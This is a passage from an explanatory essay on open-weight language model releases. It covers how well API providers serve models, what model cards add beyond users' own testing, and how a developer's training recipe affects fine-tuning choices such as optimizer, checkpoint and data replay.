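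Most endpoints for newer models also score close to the reference, and a few score far below it. All 11 endpoints in Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* scored between 95% and 101%. Twenty-two of the 25 endpoints measured for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, scored between 95% and 99%, and the other three scored 77%, 73% and 67%.

In Epoch AI's earlier tests, providers served GLM-4.6, which was new at the time, noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. If that is typical, good serving instructions are most useful in the first weeks after a release, before providers have found the mistakes themselves. Some of the gap had nothing to do with instructions, though, because Epoch AI counted a request as a wrong answer if the provider was too busy to handle it after several tries.

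### Which losses better documents could prevent

Artificial Analysis says that providers trade accuracy for speed and lower cost, and sometimes ship bugs. Better instructions can help with the bugs, but not with a provider's deliberate choice to run the model more cheaply.

When the index launched, DeepInfra sold two versions of gpt-oss-120b. The standard version scored 97% and produced 45 tokens per second, while "Turbo" scored 84% and produced 180. DeepInfra presumably had the same instructions for both, so it seems to have deliberately accepted a lower score for more speed. CompactifAI, which sells heavily compressed models, scored 36.7% on the mathematics test that Willison discussed, probably because of the compression.

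The amount of compression doesn't reliably predict a provider's score by itself. According to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 (Max) APIプロバイダーのベンチマークと分析*, DeepInfra and Nebius both served GLM-5.2 with weights labelled as four-bit, but DeepInfra scored 73% and Nebius 100%. Price isn't a reliable predictor either. In Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*, the cheapest endpoint cost $0.45 per task and scored 96%, while the most expensive cost $34.52 and scored 67%. Customers therefore can't assume that a low score means the provider was saving money, or that paying more will avoid one.

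Output length doesn't settle the cause either. Endpoints below the reference generally returned fewer tokens, and the worst returned about half as many. This could be cost cutting, since shorter outputs take less computing time, or outdated software, which was the cause at Azure's endpoint and would have looked the same. The reason for a low output limit is also unclear. A sentence in the usage guidance would fix the limit if the provider set it without knowing how much room the model needs, but not if the provider set it to free up GPUs.

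The Enforcer and the renaming of tool calls belong to neither group. Moonshot had both in its own service, but users of the weights did not. A competent programmer who is told to rename old tool calls can write that step in a few minutes. The Enforcer is a larger piece of software, so a model developer would help more by publishing the code than by describing it.

### Tests as part of the release

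Developers have begun to publish tests alongside their instructions. Moonshot released its Kimi Vendor Verifier with Kimi K2.6 in 2026. The verifier has six parts, each meant to expose a particular kind of fault.

- A preliminary check confirms that the service enforces the right temperature, top-p and other settings. A provider has to pass it before running the rest.
- OCRBench, which asks the model to read text in images, takes five minutes and shows whether image input works at all.
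- MMMU Pro uses more varied images to find mistakes in how the software prepares them.
- AIME 2025 requires very long answers. These reveal damage from compression, and errors in the memory of earlier tokens, that short tests miss.
- A tool-calling test measures whether the model calls tools at the right times and in the right format.
- SWE-Bench sets complete programming tasks. Moonshot runs this one itself and hasn't published its version, which depends on a separate isolated environment.

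For three of these tests, Moonshot also published its own service's scores and the settings it used. On AIME 2025, for example, the target is 98.4% with up to 98,304 tokens of output. Running the whole suite took about 15 hours on 16 GPUs, which is affordable for a provider but not for most hobbyists. Moonshot also gives providers early access to new models so that they can find faults before the public does, and it plans to publish a ranking of the providers' results.

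OpenAI published Kundel's guide six days after releasing gpt-oss. It comes with a script that sends tool-calling requests to an endpoint and checks whether the model picks the right tool and whether the replies have the right structure. To pass, an endpoint needs no invalid requests and more than 90% on two measures, pass@k and pass^k. The first is the share of tasks that the model gets right at least once in k attempts, and the second is the share that it gets right every time. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

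pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k

An endpoint that fails one call in 20 (p = 0.95) scores above 99.9% on pass@k with four attempts but only 81% on pass^k, so it would pass only the first measure. Kundel describes the script as a quick check for major faults. For a fuller check, OpenAI released the programs it used to test vLLM's version of the model on mathematics, science and health questions, so that providers can compare their scores with the published ones.

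A test can find mistakes that the person running the model doesn't suspect. Azure's engineers could have read all the documentation on reasoning effort without learning that their copy of vLLM ignored the setting. Target scores also help to distinguish a weak model from a badly served one. Moonshot says it built the verifier for this reason, because users who can't tell the difference will blame the model. Customers can also run the tests without access to the provider's machines. This makes tests useful against cost cutting that lowers quality, since a provider may restore quality, or lose the customer, once the customer can see the drop.

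Tests based on scores are still slow and imprecise. Willison wanted a simple set of test cases with known answers, but pointed out that models don't give the same output every time, even at a temperature of 0. The chat template doesn't have this problem, because it always turns the same conversation into the same tokens. A developer could publish a few dozen conversations with the exact token sequence each should produce, including some with empty messages, old tool calls and different effort levels. Comparing a provider's sequences with these would take seconds and need no GPU. It would have caught the missing ending and the stray list in Kimi K2's prompts, and probably Azure's fault, because the effort level is written into the prompt. Output limits and compression take effect after the prompt is complete, so finding problems with them would still require running the model.

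## Choosing and judging a model: what the model card adds to testing it yourself

Someone who can run a model properly still has to decide whether to use it. Anyone with the weights can test the model on the intended job, so a model card adds value only if it contains information that testing wouldn't provide, or would take more time or money to provide.

### What cards contain

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, then at Google, proposed model cards in 2019. *RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) describes their aim as standardising ethical reporting, clarifying a model's intended uses, and documenting its risks and limitations. Besides technical details and test results, a card was meant to cover ethical considerations and the uses that the developer advises against. Hugging Face later adopted the format, and its standard template includes a section on bias, risks and limitations,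 though developers can leave it out.

In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) analysed 74,970 models that were on Hugging Face on 1 October 2022 and found that 32,111 (43%) had a card. They used keywords to detect which sections each card contained.

| Section | Share of all cards | Share among the 100 most downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
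| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Nearly all popular models now have a card. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) found cards for 993 of the top 1,000 models on the site, though some cards did not clearly name the base model. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reviewed 100 cards, and over 90% gave the architecture, the computing requirements and the measures used in testing. Only about 60% listed uses the model was unsuited for. This sample was small and chosen differently from Liang and colleagues', so its higher rates don't prove that cards have improved.

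Information about risks is still scarce. Rao and colleagues examined 450,000 cards from July 2024 and found that 14% reported risks. Of those, 96% had copied the text from a set of 2,672 cards. Some copying is reasonable, because a fine-tuned model often inherits the faults of the original, but a copied paragraph is no evidence that anyone tested the new version.

### What testing can and cannot reveal

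The table below sorts the contents of a good card by how much a person with the weights could find out alone.

| Information | What testing reveals | What only the developer can add |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on a task | The score on the user's own examples | Little |
| Speed and memory use | Exact figures for the user's own computers | Little |
| Refusals | How often the model refuses the requests tried | Whether the developer trained it to refuse them |
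| Training data | Fragments that the model repeats from memory | The sources and what the developer filtered out |
| Test contamination (test questions in the training data) | A lower score on new questions than on the public test | Which questions the training data contained |
| Upstream models (models that generated training data or graded answers) | Hints, such as a familiar writing style | Their names and how the developer used them |
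| Tests the model has already failed | Only the failures that the user happens to find again | The full list |

A developer's published accuracy score adds little for users who can measure accuracy on their own task. It still helps people narrow a long list of models, and comparing results against it can reveal that a host is serving a model incorrectly, as happened with gpt-oss on Azure.

Contamination is harder to deal with because repeating the test doesn't reveal it. Suppose a model can answer 60% of new questions in some subject, but 30% of the questions in the public test were in its training data and it remembers all of those answers. Its score is

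0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 60% = 72%

A careful user who reruns the test will also get 72%. Writing 200 new questions would probably reveal the problem, since the score should fall by 12 percentage points and the margin of error would be about 7. Even then, the user couldn't be sure that the new questions weren't harder. The developer can search the training data for the test questions and report the result in one sentence.

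Testing reveals even less about upstream models. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, describe a "hidden heritage problem". Many developers train on text generated by another company's model, or use another model to judge answers, and rarely disclose this in a standard way. Users can't tell from testing whether a model's refusals come from the developer's own safety training or from the upstream model. If researchers later discover a bias in the upstream model, users have no way of knowing that the model they downloaded may share it.

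### An example: two speech recognition models

Rao and colleagues ran an experiment using two speech-to-text models, OpenAI's whisper-large-v3 and Nvidia's canary-1b. The experiment also used a report of a real incident in which a speech recognition model made up violent language and false details, particularly during long pauses.

Suppose a clinic wants to use one of the two models to transcribe consultations, and tests both on 300 randomly chosen clips (the figures here are invented). The first gets 5% of words wrong and the second 6%, and neither makes up a sentence during the test, so the clinic prefers the first. But the first model makes up a sentence in 4% of clips that contain a long pause. Only 5% of clips have one, so the fault affects 0.2% of clips overall.

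If a fault occurs in a share p of clips, the chance that a test of n clips misses it is

(1 − p)^n

| Test | Chance of missing the fault |
|---|---|
| 300 random clips | 55% |
| 2,040 random clips | 1.7% |
| 100 clips with long pauses | 1.7% |

If the developer mentions the fault in the card, the clinic can test 100 clips with long pauses instead of 2,040 random ones. At $2 to check each clip, the warning saves about $3,900. The clinic still needs the test, because a general warning doesn't show how often the fault occurs in consultations. It should also run the same test on the second model, whose developer may have found the same fault without mentioning it, or may never have looked for it. Depending on the results, the clinic might switch models or cut the silences out of its recordings.

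The saving depends on what the clinic could learn elsewhere. Once the incident is public, a short search may turn up the same warning. A developer's list of known faults is therefore most useful soon after release, before users have found and reported them.

General warnings are also easy to reconstruct. Rao and colleagues built a tool, RiskRAG, that finds cards for similar models and uses a language model to turn their risk sections into a list for the new model. In a test on 215 popular models whose developers had written about risks, it used ten similar cards for each model and recovered about 75% of the risks the developers had listed, according to an automated comparison of meaning. It also produced many risks the developers hadn't listed, some of them relevant. A risk section is therefore most valuable when it reports what the developer learned from this particular model, since a general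 warning that a language model may be biased or make things up adds very little.

### Whether cards change what people do

Rao and colleagues tested whether risk information affects people's choice of model. They recruited 38 AI developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals, who each chose between two models after reading short descriptions. They then read about an incident and either the risk sections of the original model cards or reports generated by RiskRAG, and could switch models. Each person did this twice, once with each kind of report. With the original cards, 76% of the developers and 62% of the designers switched, compared with 82% and 70% with the RiskRAG reports.

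These are large numbers, but they can't be attributed entirely to the cards. Everyone read about an incident at the same time, and no group read about the incident alone. Being asked to reconsider may also have encouraged people to switch. Rao and colleagues deliberately picked pairs in which neither model was clearly the right choice, so the experiment can't show whether the second choices were better. The developers and media professionals became less confident after reading the reports, which may be appropriate if they had underestimated the risks.

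Liang and colleagues ran an experiment on Hugging Face to estimate how detailed model cards affect downloads. They selected 42 fairly popular models that had no card or one of at most 100 words, and a Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for them, averaging about 600 words. The estimated effect is the change in these models' average weekly downloads from the three weeks before the new cards to the three weeks after, minus the change in a control group of 92 similar models without new cards.

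| Batch | Models given cards | Change in their downloads | 95% confidence interval | Change in the control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (week of 7 November 2022) | 26 | +2.2% | −1.5% to +5.9% | +2.4% |
| Second (week of 14 November 2022) | 16 | +29.0% | +10.6% to +47.5% | No significant change |

The first batch showed no benefit, while the second showed a large one with a wide margin of error. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This explanation is not very convincing, because Thanksgiving fell on 24 November that year, within three weeks of both uploads, and the control models were exposed to the same holiday. With so few models, a handful that became popular for unrelated reasons could explain much of the difference between the batches.

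Each card took about 40 minutes to write. The employee presumably relied mostly on public information, which a user could have gathered in a similar time. A card like this might save each reader up to 40 minutes, which adds up for a model with thousands of users. The experiment didn't test the effect of information that only the developer has.

Downloads are also a weak measure of benefit. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning From the Best* that download counts include automated requests from scripts and applications. A company whose software fetches a model every night adds far more downloads than a hospital that fetches it once and uses it on thousands of patients. A good card can also reduce downloads, because people can learn from it that a model is wrong for their purpose. That would help them, but it would count against the card in Liang and colleagues' analysis.

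### Why popular models don't have deeper safety documentation

Chae and colleagues surveyed the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026.

| What the model had | Number of models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A model card | 498 | 99.6% |
| An explicit licence | 425 | 85.0% |
| Safety-specific fields | 376 | 75.2% |
| An acceptable-use policy | 106 | 21.2% |

They measured the depth of each model's documentation by counting words related to safety and governance, using categories from the US standards agency NIST. Popularity, measured by downloads, explained less than 1% of the variation in the word counts (R² < 0.01). The developer mattered more. Meta and Google used many of these words, while the documentation for Alibaba's Qwen models used relatively few.

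The word count is a crude measure. Its word list includes general terms such as "capabilities", "environment" and "synthetic", and "capabilities" counts towards the category for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. More than half of the models (256) matched that category, but so many developers are unlikely to have been discussing weapons. The word count also can't distinguish a detailed test result from a copied disclaimer.

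Comparing only the top 500 models also leaves out the contrast between popular and obscure ones. Wu and colleagues compared the two across 66,909 models on Hugging Face. The cards of the top 10% by downloads had a median length of 451 words, compared with 234 for the bottom 80%. Popular cards also had more code examples and links to papers. The differences were modest. If one card were picked at random from each group, the popular one would be longer about 65% of the time. Wu and colleagues don't claim that longer cards cause popularity, and well-known developers may have more staff to write them. The findings are compatible with Chae and colleagues' result. Popular models tend to have more documentation, but among the most popular, more downloads aren't associated with more discussion of safety.

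One explanation is that users don't value the safety information. Many people download a model to experiment or to do low-risk work, and a working code example is more useful to them than a description of the model's failures. Another explanation is that users would value the information but can't tell in advance which developers supply it. Anyone can read a card before downloading the model and see whether it has a risk section, but they can't see whether that section is accurate and complete. A developer who spends weeks testing a model and reports its failures honestly may get no more downloads than one who copies a paragraph, and may get fewer because the honest card looks worse.

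Chae and colleagues' data can't show which explanation is right, because downloads also depend on a model's ability, size and reputation. The first explanation probably accounts for most downloads. The second is more plausible for people choosing a model for sensitive work, because most participants in Rao and colleagues' experiment reconsidered when they had relevant information.

From January 2025, US health regulators required certified health-record software to provide a "model card" of 31 facts about any predictive tool it included, such as a sepsis alert. These facts included the tool's training data, its known risks and how its developer had validated it, according to Nonalgorithmic's blog essay *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). The government removed the requirement in October 2026 (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*).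 When regulators proposed the change, they cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. The requirement was less than two years old, so the missing evidence may only mean that few people had looked for it.

Cases in which a wrong or missing card led to a failure would be better evidence. Rao and colleagues think poor disclosure of risks probably contributes to the growing number of AI incidents, but they don't trace any particular incident to a card. The made-up speech in their example was a fault in the model, and we don't know whether a clearer warning would have changed how people used it.

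### Whether readers can trust a card

Developers write their own model cards and have an incentive to make their models look good. Chae and colleagues acknowledge this and cite earlier research that found a gap between the performance developers claimed and the results independent users got. They recommend outside audits, checks by hosting sites and community testing.

The objection is weak for claims that users can check, because anyone with the weights can rerun a published test and could expose an invented score. The objection is strongest for facts about training, which are also the facts that add the most to a user's own testing. A user can't verify a list of data sources, or a statement that the developer used no upstream models.

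Admissions are more credible than reassurances because a developer gains little by inventing a fault. In the speech recognition example, suppose that 30% of such models make up text during pauses, and that developers whose models have the fault mention it half the time. A specific warning then makes the fault almost certain. If the card has no warning, the chance of the fault falls only from 30% to

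0.15 / (0.15 + 0.70) = 18%

If developers mentioned the fault only 14% of the time, the chance would still be 27%. Users should therefore take a specific warning seriously but treat its absence as very weak evidence of safety. Copied warnings are an exception, because the developer may never have looked for the fault in this model.

More specific statements would also be easier to check. Chae and colleagues propose a card template in which developers name the upstream models, state what proportion of the training data came from them, and describe how the model was observed to behave under particular kinds of misuse, such as harmful requests disguised as role play. Scores on standard safety tests are optional, which is sensible for readers who have the weights, because they can run those tests themselves. They can also try to reproduce the observed behaviour if the developer describes the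 method. An auditor would need the developer's data and records to check the statements about training.

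## Fine-tuning with and without knowledge of the original training

People often want to adapt a released model to their own needs. A law firm may fine-tune one on its contracts, and a university on a language the developer neglected. Fine-tuning continues the developer's training, so the best way to do it can depend on how the developer trained the model. The weight files contain the result of that training but almost no information about how it was done.

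### The choices in a fine-tuning run

A fine-tuning program repeats a short cycle thousands of times. It shows the model a batch of examples and calculates the loss, which measures how badly the model predicted the text. It then computes the gradient, which shows how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and moves the weights a small distance in a direction that should lower the loss. Before starting, the person running the program has to make the following choices.

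| Choice | What it involves | What the best choice may depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | Developers often publish a base model and a version tuned for conversation, and sometimes earlier copies | What the developer did in the last stages of training |
| Template | How to lay out the new examples | The format the developer trained with |
| Optimizer | The rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights | The optimizer the developer used |
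| Learning rate | How large each change is | The optimizer, the model's size and the developer's own rates |
| Data mixture | Whether to mix general text with the new examples | What the model learned from originally |
| Method | Whether to change all the weights or train a small addition | How much the model has to learn |

Using the original chat template is usually easiest, because developers publish it with the tokenizer. Someone who formats the fine-tuning examples differently may later serve the model with a format that doesn't match those examples.

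The usual small addition is LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains two thin matrices, B and A, for each large matrix W₀ that it adapts. The model then calculates with

W = W₀ + s·BA

where s is a fixed scaling factor. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, which means that B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, the two thin matrices hold 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. LoRA therefore needs much less memory than full fine-tuning, which changes every weight.

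### How Adam and Muon change the weights

The simplest optimizer subtracts the gradient G, multiplied by the learning rate η, from the weights. Adam, the most widely used optimizer for language models, also keeps a running average of recent gradients, M, and another of their squares, V:

M ← β₁M + (1 − β₁)G

V ← β₂V + (1 − β₂)G²

W ← W − η·M / (√V + ε)

The β values set how quickly old gradients lose influence on the two averages, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Adam also corrects both averages for having started at zero. Dividing by √V gives each weight its own step size, so a weight with small gradients can move as far as one with large gradients.

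Muon, which dates from 2024, treats each matrix as a whole:

M ← βM + G

W ← W − η·O(M)

Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns of different strengths. The function O keeps the patterns in M but gives them all the same strength.

Suppose the first gradient for a block of four weights has 2 in the top left and bottom right corners and 1 in the other two. Adam divides each number by its own size, so it moves all four weights by η. The gradient is also the sum of two patterns. One has a strength of 3 and moves all four weights together. The other has a strength of 1 and moves the two diagonal pairs in opposite directions. Muon makes the patterns equally strong, so they cancel out in the top right and bottom left corners and only the other two weights move.

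Over a whole training run, these differences leave a trace in the weights. In *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) trained a small language model, GPT-2, once with each optimizer and measured the stable rank of its matrices, which is roughly the number of patterns that matter in each. The average was 66 with Adam and 115 with Muon. An expert might therefore be able to guess a developer's optimizer from the weights alone, though this would be harder than the comparison suggests, because a user normally has no second model of the same design to compare.

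### Fine-tuning with a different optimizer

Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026), in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, tested whether it matters if fine-tuning uses a different optimizer from pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. They pretrained two models with 561 million weights each, one with Adam and one with Muon. They then fine-tuned both on Wikipedia articles with each optimizer, trying a range of learning rates and keeping the best result.

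The table gives perplexity as a fraction of its value before fine-tuning. Perplexity is roughly the number of tokens the model's prediction is split between, so lower is better.

| Fine-tuning method | Model pretrained with Muon | Model pretrained with Adam |
|---|---|---|
| All weights, Muon | 0.716 | 0.719 |
| All weights, Adam | 0.739 | 0.710 |
| LoRA, Muon | 0.719 | 0.723 |
| LoRA, Adam | 0.733 | 0.721 |

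With full fine-tuning, each model did better with its original optimizer. Switching optimizers raised perplexity by 3.2% for the Muon model and 1.3% for the Adam model. Qu and colleagues think the mismatched optimizer changes the weights in ways that don't fit their existing structure, which damages what the model has already learned. Their finding that mismatched models needed lower learning rates supports this.

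LoRA, which limits how far the model can move from its original weights, closed 39% of the gap for the Muon model and 78% for the Adam model. The 78% figure overstates the benefit, because LoRA made both of the Adam model's results worse and the gap shrank because the better one worsened more. Full fine-tuning with the wrong optimizer (0.719) beat LoRA with the right one (0.721).

The team also fine-tuned Llama 2-7B, a Meta model pretrained with Adam. After full fine-tuning on mathematics problems, it scored 61.7% on GSM8K with Adam and 57.4% with Muon. The gap was about one point on programming, within the variation between runs, and there was no gap on commonsense questions. With LoRA, both optimizers scored about 59.6% on mathematics.

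### Whether the mismatch is to blame

Muon may have done worse on Llama because Meta had trained the model with Adam, or because Muon is worse at learning mathematics from a small dataset. Some evidence supports the second explanation. *Muonᵖ* (2026), which proposes a modified version of Muon, reports that ordinary Muon did worse than Adam in fine-tuning even when the starting checkpoint had been trained with Muon. Liu and colleagues also found that Muon could lose its advantage on mathematics when they used it for both the original training and fine-tuning, possibly because it is better at memorising examples than at picking up patterns from a few of them.

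Zhao, Wertheimer and colleagues (2026) replied directly to Qu and colleagues in *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages*. Zhao's team pretrained models with 1.2 billion weights and fine-tuned them on a broad mixture of instructions. Here are the models' average scores on six tests.

| Pretraining | Fine-tuned with Adam | Fine-tuned with Muon |
|---|---|---|
| 24 billion tokens, Adam | 15.8 | 17.2 |
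| 24 billion tokens, Muon | 17.0 | 18.8 |
| 193 billion tokens, Adam | 22.0 | 21.9 |
| 193 billion tokens, Muon | 24.7 | 27.6 |

After the shorter pretraining, fine-tuning with Muon was better for both models by 1.4 and 1.8 points, so matching the optimizers hardly mattered. A larger experiment at this scale, with seven blends of Adam and Muon in each stage, also showed no consistent benefit from matching. Zhao and colleagues conclude that people can choose the fine-tuning optimizer largely without regard to the one used in pretraining.

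Their longer runs fit that conclusion less well. After pretraining on 193 billion tokens, fine-tuning with Muon made no difference to the model pretrained with Adam but added 2.9 points to the one pretrained with Muon. The team repeated only the fine-tuning, so some of this could be a chance difference between the two pretrained models. But published models are usually pretrained for much longer than this, so the lower half of the table is more relevant.

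Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned six published models with up to 14 billion weights, all pretrained with Adam. Five of them had a higher average score when fine-tuned with Muon than with Adam. One of the five, Llama 2-7B, scored 52.3% on GSM8K with Muon and 50.4% with Adam, the reverse of Qu and colleagues' result. Both teams tried several learning rates, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain the disagreement. The training data may explain it, since Qu and colleagues used only mathematics problems for that comparison and Zhao and colleagues used a broad mixture.

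In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues continued training on the original kind of data. Matched optimizers did better when every model used the same fixed learning rate, but the advantage disappeared when the rate was tuned for each combination. Models pretrained with Muon often needed twice the rate that suited those pretrained with Adam. A user with time to tune the rate may therefore need only some extra runs to make up for a mismatch, while a user who copies a rate from another model gets a worse result.

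Studies agree more about forgetting, the loss of general ability during fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both found that models forgot less when fine-tuned with the same optimizer used in pretraining. In *Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms* (2026), two small models pretrained with Adam forgot 1.6 and 2.1 times as much when fine-tuned with Muon-based methods as with Adam, and the paper attributes part of this to the optimizer mismatch. In the one contrary result, from *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) found that Muon preserved more of a model's general ability to follow instructions, at a learning rate about a third of Adam's.

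A developer can name the optimizer it used with one word in a model card. Most users would guess correctly anyway, since most open models were pretrained with Adam, but Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 were pretrained with Muon. Assuming Adam is riskiest for users of models like these, because the largest penalties for switching optimizers, in both Qu and colleagues' small models and Zhao and colleagues' longer runs, came from using Adam on a model pretrained with Muon.

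### Why an earlier checkpoint can be a better start

Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, a practice called decay. The smaller steps let the weights settle, which improves the model's test scores. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) compared models trained with various forms of decay to models whose learning rate stayed constant after a short warm-up. They fine-tuned all the models on the same data and tuned the learning rate for each.

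The table shows how many points the constant-rate model scored above or below the best model with decay. Mid-training is an extra stage of training on high-quality data between pretraining and fine-tuning.

| Model and training | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | −1.7 | +0.3 |
| 8 billion weights | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| 1 billion weights, with mid-training | −0.1 | +0.8 |
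| 8 billion weights, with mid-training | −2.1 | +1.1 |
| 1 billion weights, 2 trillion tokens | −1.5 | +0.7 |
| 1 billion weights, 2 trillion tokens, with mid-training | −0.3 | +1.4 |

The gains after fine-tuning are small, but the order reversed in all six cases. The comparison is also demanding, because the constant-rate model was measured against the best of several alternatives each time.

Yano and colleagues explain the result by the shape of the loss around the final weights. Near a low point, moving a weight by a distance d raises the loss by about

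½·h·d²

where h measures how sharply the loss curves. The models with decay ended up in places where the curvature was two to three times as high, so the same change during fine-tuning would do two to three times as much damage to what they had learned. Among the 1B models, those with higher curvature also tended to score lower after fine-tuning (a correlation of −0.71), but there were only a few models to compare.

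Someone who downloads a finished model can't undo the learning rate decay, but the developer can also publish a checkpoint saved just before the decay began. This takes little extra work if training used a common schedule that keeps the learning rate constant for most of the run and lowers it only in a short final phase. Under the other common schedule, cosine decay, the rate falls through almost the whole run, so there is no such checkpoint to publish.

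Developers often save their best data for the end of training, so a checkpoint from before the learning-rate decay may not have been trained on it. Yano and colleagues' experiments avoided this drawback because they trained the constant-rate models on the same data as the others. But a user choosing between two published checkpoints might have to give up some knowledge in return for easier fine-tuning, and would need to try both.

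Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, ask developers to publish the optimizer's running averages along with the earlier checkpoint. In their experiments with small models, ordinary fine-tuning would have needed 2.8 to 9.9 times as much new data to match a single continuous run that introduced the new data during the final decay. They think this is probably because the continuous run didn't have to restart the optimizer or raise the learning rate again. They didn't test this with another developer's checkpoint, so the benefit to an outside user is uncertain. The files would also be large. Adam keeps two averages for each weight, which for an 8B model take up 64GB at four bytes per number, compared with 16GB for the weights at two bytes each.

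Weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step and is separate from learning-rate decay, is another hidden setting with this kind of effect. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) varied it in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*. For a 1B model with long pretraining, the usual value of 0.1 gave the best base model, but 0.3 gave the best results after fine-tuning. A user comparing two base models by their published scores could therefore pick the one that adapts less well. The weight decay value is only a rough guide to which model will adapt better, and a short fine-tuning trial of each would be more reliable.

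### Mixing in the original data

Fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples makes a model worse at other things. One remedy, known as replay, is to mix some pretraining data with the new examples. In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models with 41 million to 1.27 billion weights on 12 kinds of text. They found that a mix with 1% pretraining data prevented most forgetting and had almost no effect on how well the models learned the new material.

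They fitted this formula for a model's loss on general text after fine-tuning:

L = L₀ + A·D^β / ((1 + B·p)·N)^α + E

Here L₀ is the loss before fine-tuning, D is the number of new tokens, N is the number of weights and p is the share of original data. The other letters are constants that differ by type of text. For scientific papers B is 544, so setting p to 1% has the same effect as making the model 6.4 times larger. With 30 million new tokens, the formula gives these increases in loss:

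| Model size | No original data | 1% original data |
|---|---|---|
| 41 million weights | 0.68 | 0.22 |
| 1.27 billion weights | 0.11 | 0.07 |

The remedy makes much less difference to the larger model, which forgets less anyway. Many of the models that people download are larger than any that Bethune and colleagues tested.

Replay can also help with the new task. Kotha and Liang pretrained models with 150 million weights on web text and fine-tuned them on 4 million tokens from one of three new subjects. Mixing in web text during fine-tuning reduced the loss on the new subject. To do as well without replay, the models would have needed 1.87 times as much new data for instruction following, 1.49 times for mathematics and 1.09 times for code.

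This is valuable to people who can't get more data, such as those working on a language with few written texts, but it requires more computing. If a share r of the training steps uses old data, the run needs 1/(1 − r) times as many steps to cover the same new data, so a half-and-half mixture doubles the computing required.

### Public substitutes for withheld data

Meta has not released the pretraining data for its Llama models, so Kotha and Liang used public text instead when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. To teach the model Basque, they mixed 200 million tokens of Basque with text from SlimPajama, a public collection modelled on typical pretraining data. Accuracy on Basque questions rose by up to 2% compared with training on Basque alone. They also fine-tuned the conversational version of the model to navigate websites, and mixing in public instruction data raised accuracy by up to 4.5%.

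Public substitutes therefore work, but these experiments can't show whether the original data would have worked better. Resemblance to the original data may matter, since general instruction data helped more in the website test than examples from a different website-navigation dataset, even though those examples were closer to the task. If resemblance does matter, the original data should do at least as well as a substitute. Researchers could easily test this directly by fine-tuning a fully open model once with its own data and once with a public substitute.

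The difference is probably small for pretraining data, because most developers draw on similar web text. It may be larger for the conversations and worked solutions used in later stages, which vary more between companies.

A developer could also publish a sample instead of the whole dataset. In Bethune and colleagues' experiments, a full fine-tuning run of the largest model used about 1.4 billion tokens, so 1% would be 14 million tokens, or around 55 megabytes of text. That is small enough to check for private or copyrighted material. The experiments drew from the full pretraining set, so someone would have to test whether a fixed sample of this size works as well.

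### Problems that standard tests don't reveal

Two models can have the same test scores and still respond differently to further training. Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, trained LoRA adapters (the small added matrices) on solutions to mathematics problems. One adapter saw 579 solutions about eight times each, and another saw 4,480 solutions once each. Both models solved about 95% of a set of test problems. Sheikh then trained the same adapters on everyday instructions, and the first model's score fell to 86.0% while the second's stayed at 94.8%.

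A third adapter was trained on the same 579 problems as the first, but with a new solution each time, and it lost nothing. The damage therefore came from repeating the same texts. Sheikh repeated the experiment with other models and always found a loss, though its size varied widely.

Someone who downloads such a model cannot detect the problem from its scores. The model card could warn them by stating how often the training repeated its examples. For people who don't know this, merging the first adapter into the model's weights and training a new one is a fairly good precaution. When Sheikh did this, the same instruction training did not harm the model. In a harsher test with a higher learning rate, it still lost 9.4 points more than the model trained on each solution once. Replaying some of the original solutions also helped, but outsiders can do that only if the developer publishes them.

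Sometimes the weights contain enough information to solve a problem whose explanation lies in the training recipe. People who adapt a model to a new language may replace its embedding table, which stores the numbers that represent each token. Nakatsuka and Kubo (2026), in *Selective Weight Decay Opens Two Mismatches*, studied why this adaptation gets slower the longer a model has been pretrained. They used OLMo 2, a fully open model whose developers published their settings and many checkpoints. Those settings exempted the embedding table from weight decay, so its numbers kept growing during training. The typical size of an entry rose from 0.068 at step 40,000 to 0.153 at step 300,000, which made the steps from any fixed learning rate smaller relative to the entries.

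The remedy is to raise the learning rate in proportion. A rate of 0.001 at the earlier checkpoint corresponds to 0.00225 at the later one. Nakatsuka and Kubo also recommend giving the new entries the same average and spread as the old ones. A user can calculate all of this from the weights, without the published settings that helped the researchers work out the cause.

### Defaults that work without the developer's help

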